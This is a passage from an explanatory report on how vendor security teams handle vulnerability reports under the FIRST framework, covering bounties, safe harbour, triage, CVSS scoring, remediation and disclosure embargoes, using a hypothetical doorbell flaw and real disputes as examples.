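Many finders also describe a sense of duty. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. They also interviewed eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, report that the interviewees most commonly described their research as a public service. Although people tend to describe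 their own motives kindly, money alone is a poor explanation for the legal risks these researchers took.

FIRST advises PSIRTs to share information from the tracking system with the finder, partly because a frustrated finder may publish before the agreed date. Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, cites a survey by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in which 92% of researchers said they had used some form of coordinated disclosure. Seventy per cent expected regular updates, while most did not expect money. Those who went public instead had often done so after communication with the vendor broke down. The survey dates from 2016, before many companies offered bounties, and people who answer a government survey on disclosure probably favour coordination more than most researchers do. But a vendor can send a short update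 every two weeks with very little effort, even if only to report that the engineers are still testing.

FIRST calls written acknowledgement the "single most effective and inexpensive tool" for rewarding finders, who can use it to build a reputation. The finder's name traditionally appears in the advisory, the release notes and the CVE entry. The PSIRT should ask finders before naming them, because some want to stay anonymous.

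Denis Tokarev's dispute with Apple suggests that a missing credit can help push a researcher to publish flaws before the vendor has fixed them. Tokarev reported several iPhone flaws in spring 2021. According to *Research Threats*, an archive kept by the campaign group disclose.io, Apple fixed one that July without naming Tokarev, then apologised and promised to add the credit in its next update. Three releases later the credit was still missing, and Tokarev published details of four flaws, some of which Apple had not yet fixed. Apple added the credit that October. Tokarev also complained of poor communication and had received no bounty, so the missing credit was probably not the only cause, though it was the easiest of the three problems to fix.

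### Do bounties improve the reports?

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a vulnerability. FIRST treats bounties as one optional way to reward finders, along with thank-you notes, company merchandise and public rankings. It asks vendors to be open about their rewards and rules.

Manion wrote "CVD program before bounty!" beside a draft US bill called the Hack Your State Department Act (CVD is coordinated vulnerability disclosure). The same order makes sense for a vendor. If a company advertises payments before it can handle reports, it will receive reports of more flaws than it can fix, and the people who send them will expect both a reply and payment.

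Bounties could plausibly raise the quality of reports. They give skilled people a reason to spend weeks on a product, and a company can pay more for reports that include a proof of concept. Bounties could also lower quality, because a sender loses nothing by submitting a weak report and might be paid for it. AI tools have made weak reports easier to produce. Bounties that rise with severity also give finders a reason to exaggerate how serious a flaw is.

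FIRST gives no figures that show how bounties affect the quality of reports. It expects finders who have close relations with a PSIRT to send better reports, earlier and more often, but that claim is about engagement in general. Simpson praises Apple for raising its rewards and improving its reporting process, but doesn't show how either change affected the reports Apple received. A vendor could roughly test this by comparing the share of reports its engineers confirm before and after a bounty starts. It would also need to count the serious flaws reported, since a bounty could bring in more poor reports and still be worth having.

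Vendors without a bounty should say so publicly, because a finder's innocent question about payment can look like blackmail. *Research Threats* describes four students who wrote to FreeHour, the maker of a timetable app, about flaws in its software. They gave the company 90 days before publication and asked whether they qualified for a bounty. FreeHour's chief executive later said that lawyers had advised the company to report them, citing the mention of payment, the 90-day "ultimatum" and changes to the app's front end. Police searched the homes of three of the students and arrested them. If the company had published a page stating what it paid for and how long it needed, both sides would have known what to expect.

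### Legal safe harbour

A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to pursue finders who act in good faith. Manion describes two parts, using the US Department of Defense's programme as an example. The organisation promises not to start legal action and, if the question comes up, to make known that the research was in good faith. FIRST covers neither promise in its service areas on stakeholders and discovery, which is surprising given how much it says there about keeping finders friendly.

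The promise not to sue should cover breaches of the company's own terms of use. Pisaniello and colleagues found that contracts were by far the most frequently cited source of legal risk, ahead of the anti-hacking laws that also worry researchers, because ordinary research often breaks the terms of service of the system being studied. The doorbell's terms, for example, might forbid anyone to "probe" or "reverse engineer" it. The company's lawyers can exempt good-faith research from that clause without a change in the law.

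A vendor's support may help a researcher who reports a flaw, but the vendor can't promise what prosecutors will do. *Research Threats* describes a programmer in Germany who found a database password in software from the company Modern Solution and reported the exposed data. Police later seized the programmer's computers, and a court imposed a fine of €3,000, even though Modern Solution had called the programmer an "ethical hacker" in its own notice about the breach.

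A company can also withdraw its promise. In 2020, according to Simpson, the voting-app maker Voatz removed legal protections for independent researchers during a dispute with MIT researchers who had found flaws in its app. HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for companies, then dropped Voatz from its platform. A stronger promise would state that it covers all research done while it was in force, whatever the company decides later.

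Governments have reduced some of the legal risk to researchers. The campaigners' article *Above the Parapets* recommends the US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers as a model, and notes that Britain promised in late 2025 to revise its Computer Misuse Act. Pisaniello and colleagues warn that researchers are unsure how long improvements based on informal decisions or non-binding guidance will last.

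### Does a bad relationship cost the vendor early warning?

FIRST argues that a vendor on hostile terms with finders can lose early notice of their research, which leaves it less time to react and makes customers think worse of it. FIRST offers no data for this, but the argument is plausible because most finders have no obligation to report at all. It would be weak if finders reported flaws just as often to vendors that threatened them.

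Interviews suggest that some researchers do not report the flaws they find. Pisaniello and colleagues found that legal risk had led researchers to abandon projects, withhold findings or "stockpile" vulnerabilities by keeping them to themselves. Stockpiling endangers customers as well as the vendor, since the flaw stays open and somebody may steal or buy the details. In *Above the Parapets*, three of the researchers said that people had offered them life-changing sums for their stockpiles and their silence. Park and Thomas chose people who had already run into legal risk, so their study can show that threats suppress reports but not how many reports vendors lose.

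Threats are fairly common among people who answer surveys about them. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) found that three-quarters of the researchers and journalists in a pilot survey had received a threat because of their work, and half had received a legal threat. The survey had over 100 respondents, according to Whittaker's newsletter, This Week in Security. Most said they had not retracted or changed their work as a result, so a threat doesn't reliably silence a finder. It may be more likely to change where the finder sends the next report. In the US government survey that Simpson cites, 60% of researchers said that possible legal action might deter them from coordinating with the vendor.

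A recent example is Microsoft's dispute with a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse, who by late May 2026 had published six flaws without waiting for fixes. Microsoft said in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that it had not received the details beforehand. It also said that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity", which many researchers read as a threat.

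Nightmare Eclipse gave a different account. CPO Magazine reported the researcher's claim that Microsoft had ignored tickets and e-mails, and added that attackers had exploited some of the flaws before Microsoft patched them. The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash* reported further allegations that Microsoft had deleted the researcher's reporting account, withheld bounties and removed a credit. The two accounts differ on whether Microsoft failed to act on an early warning or never received one.

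Within days Microsoft said it had no intention of pursuing people for conducting or publishing security research, and admitted that "some interactions have fallen short". Nightmare Eclipse said that by then other researchers had been in touch and some had handed over vulnerabilities they had found. If true, this would be the best evidence for FIRST's argument, because Microsoft would have lost reports from people who had no part in the original quarrel, but Nightmare Eclipse is the only source for it.

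Nightmare Eclipse is also an unusual finder. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) identified the researcher as a former employee of Microsoft Germany, and a former employee may have grievances that no disclosure policy would have prevented. Microsoft's softer tone didn't end the dispute. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (Arghire, 2026) reported another release in November.

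FIRST is probably right about the direction of the effect, although nobody has shown how large it is. A vendor need not wait for better figures before taking these precautions, because answering messages, giving credit and keeping lawyers out of the first reply take far less work than an emergency patch.

### Finding the flaw first

An outside finder, even a friendly one, usually has a date in mind for publishing the flaw. If the doorbell company's own testers discover the password flaw, no outsider is waiting to publish, and the company can schedule the repair around its releases and available engineers. According to FIRST's maturity document, this also leaves people free to respond when a customer or researcher reports something worse.

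PSIRT staff can look for flaws before a product's release or while it is on sale. They might run automated scanners, or attack the doorbell as an outsider who knows little about its design would. FIRST recommends extra testing for critical components from other companies. It also wants the team to keep up with new attack tools, which help it check outsiders' reports too. This work should supplement developers' own testing, since a small PSIRT can't examine every product. Employees elsewhere in the company also find flaws, and FIRST suggests crediting them as well as outside finders.

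A flaw the company finds itself still needs a target date for the fix. Without one, it may never get fixed. The company also doesn't fully control the schedule, because a student or a burglar may find the same flaw next week. FIRST says the company should score and report internal finds that affect users just as it does external ones, and publish them together with the fix. Otherwise, the company might repair the doorbell quietly and leave owners who skip updates unaware of the risk.

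## How does the team decide which reports are real and urgent?

The student's report has a case number, but nobody at the doorbell company knows yet whether she is right. The framework's third service area, triage and analysis, covers how the team finds out. FIRST divides this work into deciding what counts as a vulnerability, dealing with finders the team already knows, and reproducing the flaw. Together with a few checks that FIRST describes under remediation, these tasks give an analyst about seven questions to answer.

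FIRST says little about what to tell the finder after each one, so the replies in this table are suggestions that fit its general advice to be clear with finders.

| Question | If the answer is no or unclear | What to tell the finder |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report complete? | The case stays open while the analyst asks for more | Exactly what is missing, such as the software version |
| Is the product ours, and do we still support it? | The report goes to the right vendor, or the company considers an exception for an old product | Who makes the product, or when support ended and whether a fix is still possible |
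| Does the behaviour cross the bug bar? | The security case closes, though developers may still treat the report as an ordinary bug | Which criterion the report failed, and how to challenge the decision |
| Can we reproduce it? | The analyst asks for help before closing the case | The model, version and settings the team tried |
| Which products and versions have the flaw? | Testing continues | Whether other products share the flaw, so that she doesn't expose them by accident |
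| How severe is it? | A second analyst scores it | The score and the choices behind it |
| Who owns it? | The PSIRT takes the case to its executive sponsor | A contact and the date of the next update |

The order is flexible. An analyst often can't tell whether odd behaviour crosses the bug bar until someone has reproduced it. The company may also need to rate a flaw's severity before rejecting a report about an unsupported product, since FIRST accepts that a severe flaw can justify a fix after support has ended.

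FIRST expects even a new PSIRT to log each flaw, pass it to someone who understands the product, and track it until the company has dealt with the risk or formally accepted it.

### What counts as a vulnerability?

A bug bar is a set of written criteria for deciding which bugs count as security vulnerabilities. FIRST wants companies to write the bug bar before a product's release, agree on it across product teams and teach it to developers. If the doorbell company wrote its criteria after the student's report arrived, she could reasonably suspect that it had chosen them to exclude her report.

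Microsoft publishes its criteria for assessing flaws in Windows. It first asks whether a flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and then whether the flaw is severe enough for a security update. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance. Otherwise, it will normally consider the flaw only for the next version of Windows.

A security boundary separates code and data that have different levels of trust. For example, one user of a computer should not be able to read another's files without permission, so a flaw that allows this crosses a boundary. Microsoft classes User Account Control, the prompt that appears before a program makes system-wide changes, as "defense-in-depth" rather than a boundary. This means it gives extra protection with known limits, and Microsoft doesn't normally issue security updates for ways around it.

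For the second question, Microsoft has a separate bug bar with examples at four levels of severity. These come from its list for software on a personal computer:

| Severity | Example |
|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker runs code on the computer remotely, without extensive action by the user |
| Important | A website displays a false address in the browser's address bar |
| Moderate | Opening a Word document crashes the computer |
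| Low | Opening a picture crashes a photo viewer |

The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018) reported that under Microsoft's draft criteria, only Critical and Important flaws qualified for a security update. Under that rule, the Word crash would wait for a later version of Windows.

The bug bar is detailed enough to settle many arguments in advance. Clicking a link in an e-mail counts as normal behaviour, but typing in a web address counts as "extensive" interaction, which can reduce a Critical rating to Important. If an attacker can do more harm by combining a flaw with a feature that works as designed, Microsoft bases the rating on that greater harm. In its bug bar for online services, Microsoft rates cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, anywhere from Critical to Low depending on the data at risk.

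A smaller company could start from Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, but a doorbell maker would have to replace many of the server entries with ones about cameras and microphones.

Microsoft usefully separates the two questions, while FIRST partly blurs them. FIRST's maturity document suggests using a scoring system to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability at all, ideally the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. But a severity score can't determine whether something is a vulnerability. Suppose the doorbell had a "family mode" that deliberately let anyone on the home Wi-Fi watch the video without logging in. An analyst using the CVSS metrics would score this 6.5, and would give the same score if the open video feed were a programming mistake. The company has to decide what it promises its customers before it can interpret the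 score.

### Reproducing the flaw safely

PSIRT staff can't be experts in every product, so FIRST recommends that they agree with the product teams on who will help reproduce flaws. If the company can't afford a dedicated tester, it should at least choose in advance experts who can step in at short notice.

At the doorbell company, a tester might set up a Wi-Fi network isolated from the company's own, connect a doorbell running the same software version as the student's, and follow her steps. The isolation keeps the attack, and any malware in her files, away from other devices. For ordinary software, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) can provide the same isolation. Testers also need tools such as a debugger, which lets them examine a program as it runs.

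If the attack works, the tester tries it on other models and older versions. The student probably owns only one doorbell, but the engineers may know that two cameras use the same settings page. The engineers should also look for variants, other ways of exploiting the same mistake, because an attacker who studies the published fix may find any the team missed.

If the attack fails when the team tries it, the student may still be right. Her doorbell could have an unusual setting, or the attack might work only when two events happen in quick succession. A failed test is even harder to interpret when an AI model answers the same input differently each time. Before closing the case, the team should tell her what it tried and ask how her test differed.

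The team also needs to protect the reports and working attacks, because anyone who stole them would have instructions for attacking products that haven't been fixed. FIRST recommends limiting who can see them and storing them where a break-in on the company's main network wouldn't expose them.

### Finders with a record

Some finders repeatedly report flaws in the same company's products. FIRST recommends keeping a database of their past reports and the outcomes. A fuller profile might include a finder's languages, methods and usual products, and whether they like to present at conferences. The company should ask its lawyers what information it may collect and how long it may keep it.

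A team can use this history to handle reports from proven finders faster. FIRST's example is a finder who runs a custom fuzzer (a program that feeds unexpected input to software until it crashes) and sends in the crashes without an explanation. If the company fixes most of them, FIRST suggests skipping qualification and moving "straight to remediation". In the maturity document, FIRST is slightly more cautious and moves such reports into the analysis phase.

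The cautious version seems better, because a good record doesn't guarantee that the next report is right. Engineers will usually need to reproduce the crash anyway to check that their fix works. The fast track also doesn't help the student, who has never reported a flaw before. If regular finders' reports always go first, hers could wait behind a dozen reports of minor crashes. To avoid this, the company could give every report a quick first look and use the fast track only afterwards. It could also check occasionally how many fast-tracked reports turned out to be wrong.

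### How a CVSS score works

FIRST tells new teams to choose one scoring system and use it for every flaw. A team that doesn't use CVSS should be able to explain to customers why its own system is better. FIRST owns CVSS, so it isn't neutral, but a shared scale lets customers compare flaws in different vendors' products.

In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions to produce a "base score". Four cover how hard the attack is and three cover the damage. The eighth, called scope, asks whether the damage spreads to something under separate security control. Each answer has a fixed number. Consider a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet without logging in, and that gives the attacker total control of the product:

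| Question | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Any network | 0.85 |
| How complex is it? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much availability is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| Does the damage spread? | No (scope unchanged) | Selects the formula |

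Confidentiality is lost when an attacker reads data, integrity when an attacker changes it, and availability when the product stops working for its users. The formula subtracts each of the three damage numbers from 1, which leaves 0.44 each time, and multiplies the results. It then subtracts the product from 1 and multiplies by a constant:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87

For the difficulty of the attack, the formula multiplies the first four numbers by another constant:

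Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76. FIRST always rounds up to one decimal place, so the base score is 9.8. Scores from 9.0 to 10.0 are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

A FIRST working group assigned severity levels to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its results roughly matched those levels, so the formula's constants don't measure probability or money.

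The student's flaw would get a lower score if the attacker had to be on the doorbell's own Wi-Fi. The attack vector value would fall from 0.85 to 0.62, which would lower exploitability to 2.84. With total impact, the score would be 8.8, which is High.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* in November 2023. Its base score has 11 metrics instead of eight. One new metric separates defences that an attacker must defeat from conditions that have to be right, such as two events happening at the same moment. The user's role in an attack can now be passive, such as viewing a web page, or active, such as dismissing a warning.

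Version 4.0 also replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. If an attacker could use the doorbell to open another company's smart lock, an analyst would now rate the harm to each device.

The simple formula has gone too. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets of similar severity. Experts compared examples from the sets, and FIRST used their judgements to rank the sets and assign scores. A calculator looks up the score for the worst case in the flaw's set, then subtracts a little if the flaw is less severe. The scores should be closer to expert opinion, but analysts can no longer easily check them by hand.

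Each CVSS score now has a label that shows which groups of metrics the analyst used. "CVSS-B" means only the base metrics, without evidence about attacks or a particular customer's systems. Vendors can also add details that don't change the score, such as whether attackers could automate an attack or how urgent the vendor considers the vulnerability.

### Do people give the same flaw the same score?

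Two careful analysts could score the student's flaw differently. Under version 3.1, FIRST describes an attack from the same Wi-Fi network as "adjacent", which leads to a score of 8.8. But FIRST also tells analysts to choose "network" even if the attacker must be on the same internal network as the target. The doorbell's settings page probably uses ordinary web traffic, which can travel between networks, so an analyst could also defend choosing "network". That would raise the score to 9.8 and the rating from High to Critical. FIRST left the sentence about internal networks out of its version 4.0 guidance, which may reduce this confusion.

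Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some metrics inconsistently, even for common kinds of flaw. When 59 of them later rated the same vulnerabilities again, 68% gave different severity ratings. Differences in training between analysts can't fully explain this, because people disagreed with their own earlier ratings.

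The formula also adds some imprecision. For version 3.1, FIRST accepted deviations of up to 0.5 from the severity level its experts intended, so a combination they considered High could score from 6.6 to 9.3. A company that promises to fix Critical flaws in a week and High ones in a month therefore sets very different deadlines for scores of 9.0 and 8.9, even though the difference is smaller than the deviation FIRST accepted.

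A team can reduce the problem by having two analysts score serious flaws separately and discuss any differences. FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the vector string, a short code that records each answer. The student could see from the string that the company chose "adjacent" and dispute that choice rather than the total.

### Severe flaws and urgent flaws

*Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), stresses that CVSS measures severity, not risk. A base score describes how hard an attack would be and how much damage it could do, but not whether anyone is attacking.

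Suppose burglars on a home's Wi-Fi network are already using a flaw in one of the company's cameras to watch its video. The flaw scores 6.5 under CVSS version 3.1, while a flaw in another product that nobody outside the company knows about scores 9.8. Version 3.1 has optional "temporal" metrics for the state of attack tools and fixes, but they can only lower a score or leave it unchanged. The camera flaw stays at 6.5, and the other drops to 9.0 if no attack code exists. A company with one free engineer would still have good reason to fix the camera first.

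FIRST's framework supports this choice. Under its service for emergencies, a team can define "critical vulnerabilities" as flaws that attackers are already exploiting, zero-days (flaws with no fix available), or flaws that someone has published without coordination. The camera flaw would be critical by this definition but only Medium under CVSS. A company should avoid using "critical" for both this definition and the CVSS rating, or its engineers may not know which flaws to fix immediately.

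Outside evidence can help with flaws that are already public. FIRST runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers have exploited. Microsoft publishes an Exploitability Index for its own products alongside its severity ratings, because severity and the likelihood of attack are different.

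These sources are more useful to customers than to a PSIRT with a new private report. EPSS covers only flaws with a published CVE entry, so the doorbell company can't use it to estimate how likely an attack on the student's flaw is. It can help with a known flaw in a free library inside the doorbell. A catalogue of exploited flaws has a similar limit, and attackers may be using a flaw that isn't listed. For a private report, the team needs its own evidence, such as odd entries in product logs, complaints to customer support, or a finder who noticed the flaw while investigating a break-in.

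A customer's environment can also affect which flaws to fix first. If a factory keeps a vulnerable machine on an isolated network, its security staff can change the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent", which lowers a CVSS score of 9.8 to 8.8. A hospital might move the same flaw up its list because a failure could injure patients. FIRST added a safety rating for such cases in CVSS 4.0. The vendor can't make these adjustments for every customer, but it can explain in the advisory which environments make an attack easier or more harmful.

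The number of units in use also matters to the vendor, but CVSS scores don't account for it. A High flaw in a million doorbells might deserve attention before a Critical one in a discontinued model that 200 people still own. When there are more reports than people to check them, finders whose reports are given lower priority wait longer.

### When the company says it isn't a bug

Disputes often start when a vendor tells a finder that the product is working as intended. The vendor may well be right, since people sometimes mistake features for flaws. In the maturity document, FIRST wishes teams "good luck" in explaining that to an enthusiastic finder who hopes to become known for the discovery.

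Microsoft's position on administrators shows why these cases are hard. Microsoft doesn't treat the line between an administrator and the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, as a security boundary. It argues that administrators can already turn off security features and remove updates, so reaching the kernel gives them little they couldn't get anyway. A finder could answer that an intruder who has stolen an administrator's account may use kernel access to hide from security software. Both points are reasonable, but finders can know in advance from Microsoft's written rule that such a report will probably not lead to a security update.

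Vendors sometimes change their minds about whether a report describes a real vulnerability. In an old dispute that eWeek described, the researcher Cesar Cerrudo showed how to move from a limited Windows service account to one with full control of the system. Microsoft replied that the limited account was already trusted, that customers should treat it like an administrator's, and that Cerrudo hadn't shown how an attacker would get into it. Microsoft accepted the finding as a vulnerability after he presented it at a conference. eWeek's writer asked why the presentation had been necessary. Other finders could easily have concluded that publishing works better than arguing in private.

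The criteria also change. In the 2018 draft that The Register quoted, Microsoft said it "will" fix flaws that met both tests. In the current version, Microsoft states its "intent" to do so "where commercially reasonable", which is a weaker commitment for finders to rely on. However, in 2024 Microsoft added one security boundary and extended another, so some reports that failed the earlier test might now pass.

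FIRST tells teams to decide how to reject reports but sets out no way for the finder to appeal. In practice, a finder can send new evidence, ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to look at the case, or publish the findings. If the vendor has refused to issue a CVE identifier, the finder can also take the matter to the CVE programme.

The doorbell company could easily offer its own appeal. A second analyst, preferably from outside the product team, would read the student's objection and reply in writing by a set date. FIRST already wants teams to record how many reports fail to qualify and any discrepancies in the process, and successful appeals would show which parts of the bug bar need rewriting. If the second analyst also rejects the report, the company has little basis for asking the student to keep it secret, because it has told her that she did not find a vulnerability.

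## How are flaws fixed and made public?

If the doorbell company accepts the student's report and rates the flaw High, it has to repair the doorbells and tell their owners. The FIRST framework covers the repair in its fourth service area, remediation, and the announcement in its fifth, disclosure. In practice the two are hard to separate, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can often work out the flaw.

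### Planning releases in advance

FIRST advises companies to decide how they will release fixes before they have any to release. The PSIRT needs an inventory of every product on the market, the date when support for each one ends, and any contracts that promise certain customers longer support. It also needs to know how each product receives fixes. For example, a company's newest doorbell may update itself overnight, while an older one updates only when its owner presses a button in the phone app, and the model for apartment blocks needs a technician's visit. The same patch could reach most of the newest doorbells in a week but take months to reach the apartment blocks.

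Many vendors release fixes on a regular schedule so that customers can schedule staff to test and install them. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) gives the example of Oracle, which at the time released security fixes every quarter and published a summary of the affected products and risks five days beforehand. Vendors can also give advance notice of a single release. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced on 28 April 2016 that fixes for several High-severity flaws would follow on 3 May. A good advance notice names the product and the worst that could happen without hinting at how to attack it.

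On a quarterly schedule, a fix finished the day after a release waits almost three months for the next one. FIRST therefore tells teams to write down which flaws justify an emergency release. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and security bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, is stricter. CISA wants vendors to publish time frames for fixes and keep to them even if that means releasing outside the normal cycle.

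### Patch, workaround or accepted risk

The engineers first look for the root cause. Perhaps the phone app asks for the old password but the doorbell never checks it. They could quickly add the check to the one screen the student used, but other screens may have the same mistake, so a better patch would make the doorbell check every request that changes a setting. CISA advises developers to look for other flaws of the same type whenever they fix one.

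If the patch needs six weeks, the company may be able to offer a workaround, a change that customers can make immediately. It could tell owners to switch off the doorbell's settings page, though they then couldn't change settings when the internet is down. FIRST accepts workarounds that make a product work less well, but announcing this one would also show burglars where to look for the flaw. The company might reasonably hold the workaround back while the student is keeping quiet and nobody is attacking, but it has little reason to wait once the flaw is public.

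The company also has to decide which old models get the patch, a decision FIRST leaves to the PSIRT, the business units and customer support. Besides the flaw's severity, the doorbell company would probably consider how many old doorbells people still use and whether they can receive updates. In its multi-party guidelines, FIRST recommends publishing the end dates for both security support and general support, so buyers can tell how long a doorbell will get security fixes. If an old model gets no fix, the company can at least suggest a supported replacement.

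Vendors can repair a faulty component in an old product by moving to the component's newest version or by copying only the security fix into the version they already use (backporting). Backporting changes less code, so it is less likely to break something, but the vendor can miss a fix that nobody has labelled as a security fix. For example, the OpenSSL developers fixed a bug in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a vulnerability until May 2016. According to FIRST, vendors that had moved to the June 2015 version had the fix eleven months before those that copied only fixes with CVE identifiers.

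Before the release, testers check that the patch closes the flaw in every affected version and that the doorbell still rings. A quality engineer then approves the patch. FIRST and CISA both recommend also giving the finder the fix to test. The student knows her attack better than anyone at the company, so she may notice that a slightly different request still works. Her approval can't replace the company's own tests, because she owns only one doorbell and the company may sell ten models.

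Careful testing also makes customers more willing to install the next patch. FIRST lists a history of poor updates among the reasons people hold back, along with the fear that an update will break something and the time testing takes. It recommends separating security fixes from new features where possible, so that customers can get a fix without accepting changes they dislike, such as new menus.

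Sometimes the company leaves the flaw in place. FIRST calls this risk acceptance and wants a formal process for it whenever a fix misses its internal deadline. The company names who may accept a risk, such as the chief security officer or a risk manager, and who must be told. The PSIRT helps record the assessment in a risk register, the company's list of known risks and its decisions about them. Without such a process, a product manager could accept the risk by never scheduling the repair.

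The company is accepting a risk that falls mainly on its customers. FIRST partly addresses this problem by making the PSIRT responsible for giving customers enough information to judge the risk to their own systems. The risk register doesn't do that, because customers never see it. FIRST's multi-party guidelines usefully add a public statement explaining why there is no fix. An expiry date on each acceptance would also help, because a flaw that takes an expert to exploit this year may have a ready-made attack tool next year.

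FIRST's guidance on rejecting reports at this stage is less helpful. It gives a "security design flaw" as an example of something a company might reject, right after telling teams to look for the design or implementation flaw behind each vulnerability. The doorbell's missing password check could easily be a design flaw, and rejecting the report for that reason would leave the doorbell's owners at risk.

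### When attackers are already using the flaw

If the police discover that burglars have been using the student's attack for a month, FIRST tells the PSIRT to switch to incident handling, which is meant to shorten the time between the report and the remedy. The PSIRT opens a "situation room" with lawyers, press officers, developers, support staff and any suppliers involved. FIRST expects most companies to need both a physical room and a way to join remotely. It also reminds them to consider food and accommodation if the incident lasts a long time.

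The company must make most of these arrangements in advance. People need to know their roles and the order of work. FIRST recommends practising with tabletop exercises, in which the team talks through an imaginary emergency. One person acts as the central contact so that everyone works from the same plan. Only authorised staff speak to the press or post on social media. If a department blocks the work, the PSIRT asks senior management to step in.

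The workaround now comes first, because the burglars already know about the flaw and the owners don't. The company may also test the patch less thoroughly, which is risky if a bad update could disable a million doorbells. It could limit that risk by sending the patch to a small share of doorbells first and watching them for a few hours.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that learn of active exploitation to send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The reports go to national CSIRTs and ENISA through a single platform that opened the same day. The platform's first version accepts reports only through a web form, according to Markovic (2026) in *ENISA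 launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

Because the report is due within 24 hours, the doorbell company would need to decide who files it, register on the platform and choose the right national CSIRT before an emergency. Markovic adds that a report sent to the wrong CSIRT may be invalid.

### Who hears first?

FIRST doesn't prescribe a single order for telling people about a flaw, but its advice suggests one. If the flaw is in software that came with the chip, the doorbell company might proceed like this:

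1. It tells the chip maker, which can repair the original code and knows who else bought it.
2. The chip maker or a coordinator tells the other companies that use the code, and they agree on a publication date.
3. The student gets that date, regular updates, and the patch to test.
4. Support staff and resellers get instructions shortly before publication.
5. Everyone else learns of the flaw from the advisory, ideally when the patch is available.

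FIRST also allows a "tiered" approach, in which a vendor first tells the customers the flaw would hurt most, so a hospital might hear before a homeowner. This is defensible if the early notice prevents serious harm, but a vendor could also use it to favour its biggest accounts, and each extra recipient could leak the information. The vendor should write down its criteria for early notice before it knows which customers will benefit.

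FIRST suggests that vendors ask their lawyers to add contract clauses requiring suppliers to respond promptly to vulnerabilities. The framework's terminology could cause confusion in a contract, because the relevant heading uses "downstream" for vendors that make parts. FIRST's multi-party guidelines use the usual term, "upstream", for a company that supplies technology to another vendor.

Telling too few people about a flaw can be as harmful as telling too many. Httpoxy, a flaw that affected many web server programs, was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered several times, but nobody investigated how widely it affected similar products until an attack appeared in 2016. It received 14 CVE identifiers that year. Similarly, one program for the internet's address system included a defence against a serious flaw in 1999, but many others lacked it until a practical attack appeared in 2008. FIRST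 attributes such failures partly to vendors not knowing who else uses the same technology, and partly to some vendors keeping quiet for a competitive advantage.

### Why embargoes fail

An embargo works only if everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. CISA warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, even by accident.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of organisations in an embargo. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* organisations leaks is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 organisations, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100. The 1% is an assumption, but a vendor that adds dozens of partners to an embargo should expect a much higher risk even if it trusts each of them.

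FIRST lists many ways for an embargo to end early. A finder may lose patience with the vendor or want publicity. A vendor may publish the details by mistake. Two coordinators working on the same case may confuse each other, so FIRST recommends choosing one as the lead. Communities that share embargoed details can threaten to expel members who leak them, but that doesn't deter outsiders, who may find the same flaw independently.

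An outsider ended the embargo on Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel that together let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a computer. Many organisations package the kernel into their own versions of Linux, called distributions, so a flaw in it affects Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu, Amazon and many others. The dates below come mainly from Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, and the University of Cologne's notice to computer users, *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026).

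| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29–30 April | The researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported both flaws to the kernel's maintainers and sent patches to the mailing list of its network developers |
| 7 May | Kim sent the details and a working attack to a private list for Linux distributions, with the embargo due to end on 12 May |
| 7 May, later | An outsider published one of the flaws, and Kim published everything with the distributions' agreement |
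| 8 May | Most distributions still had no official patch, and Cologne recommended disabling three parts of the kernel |
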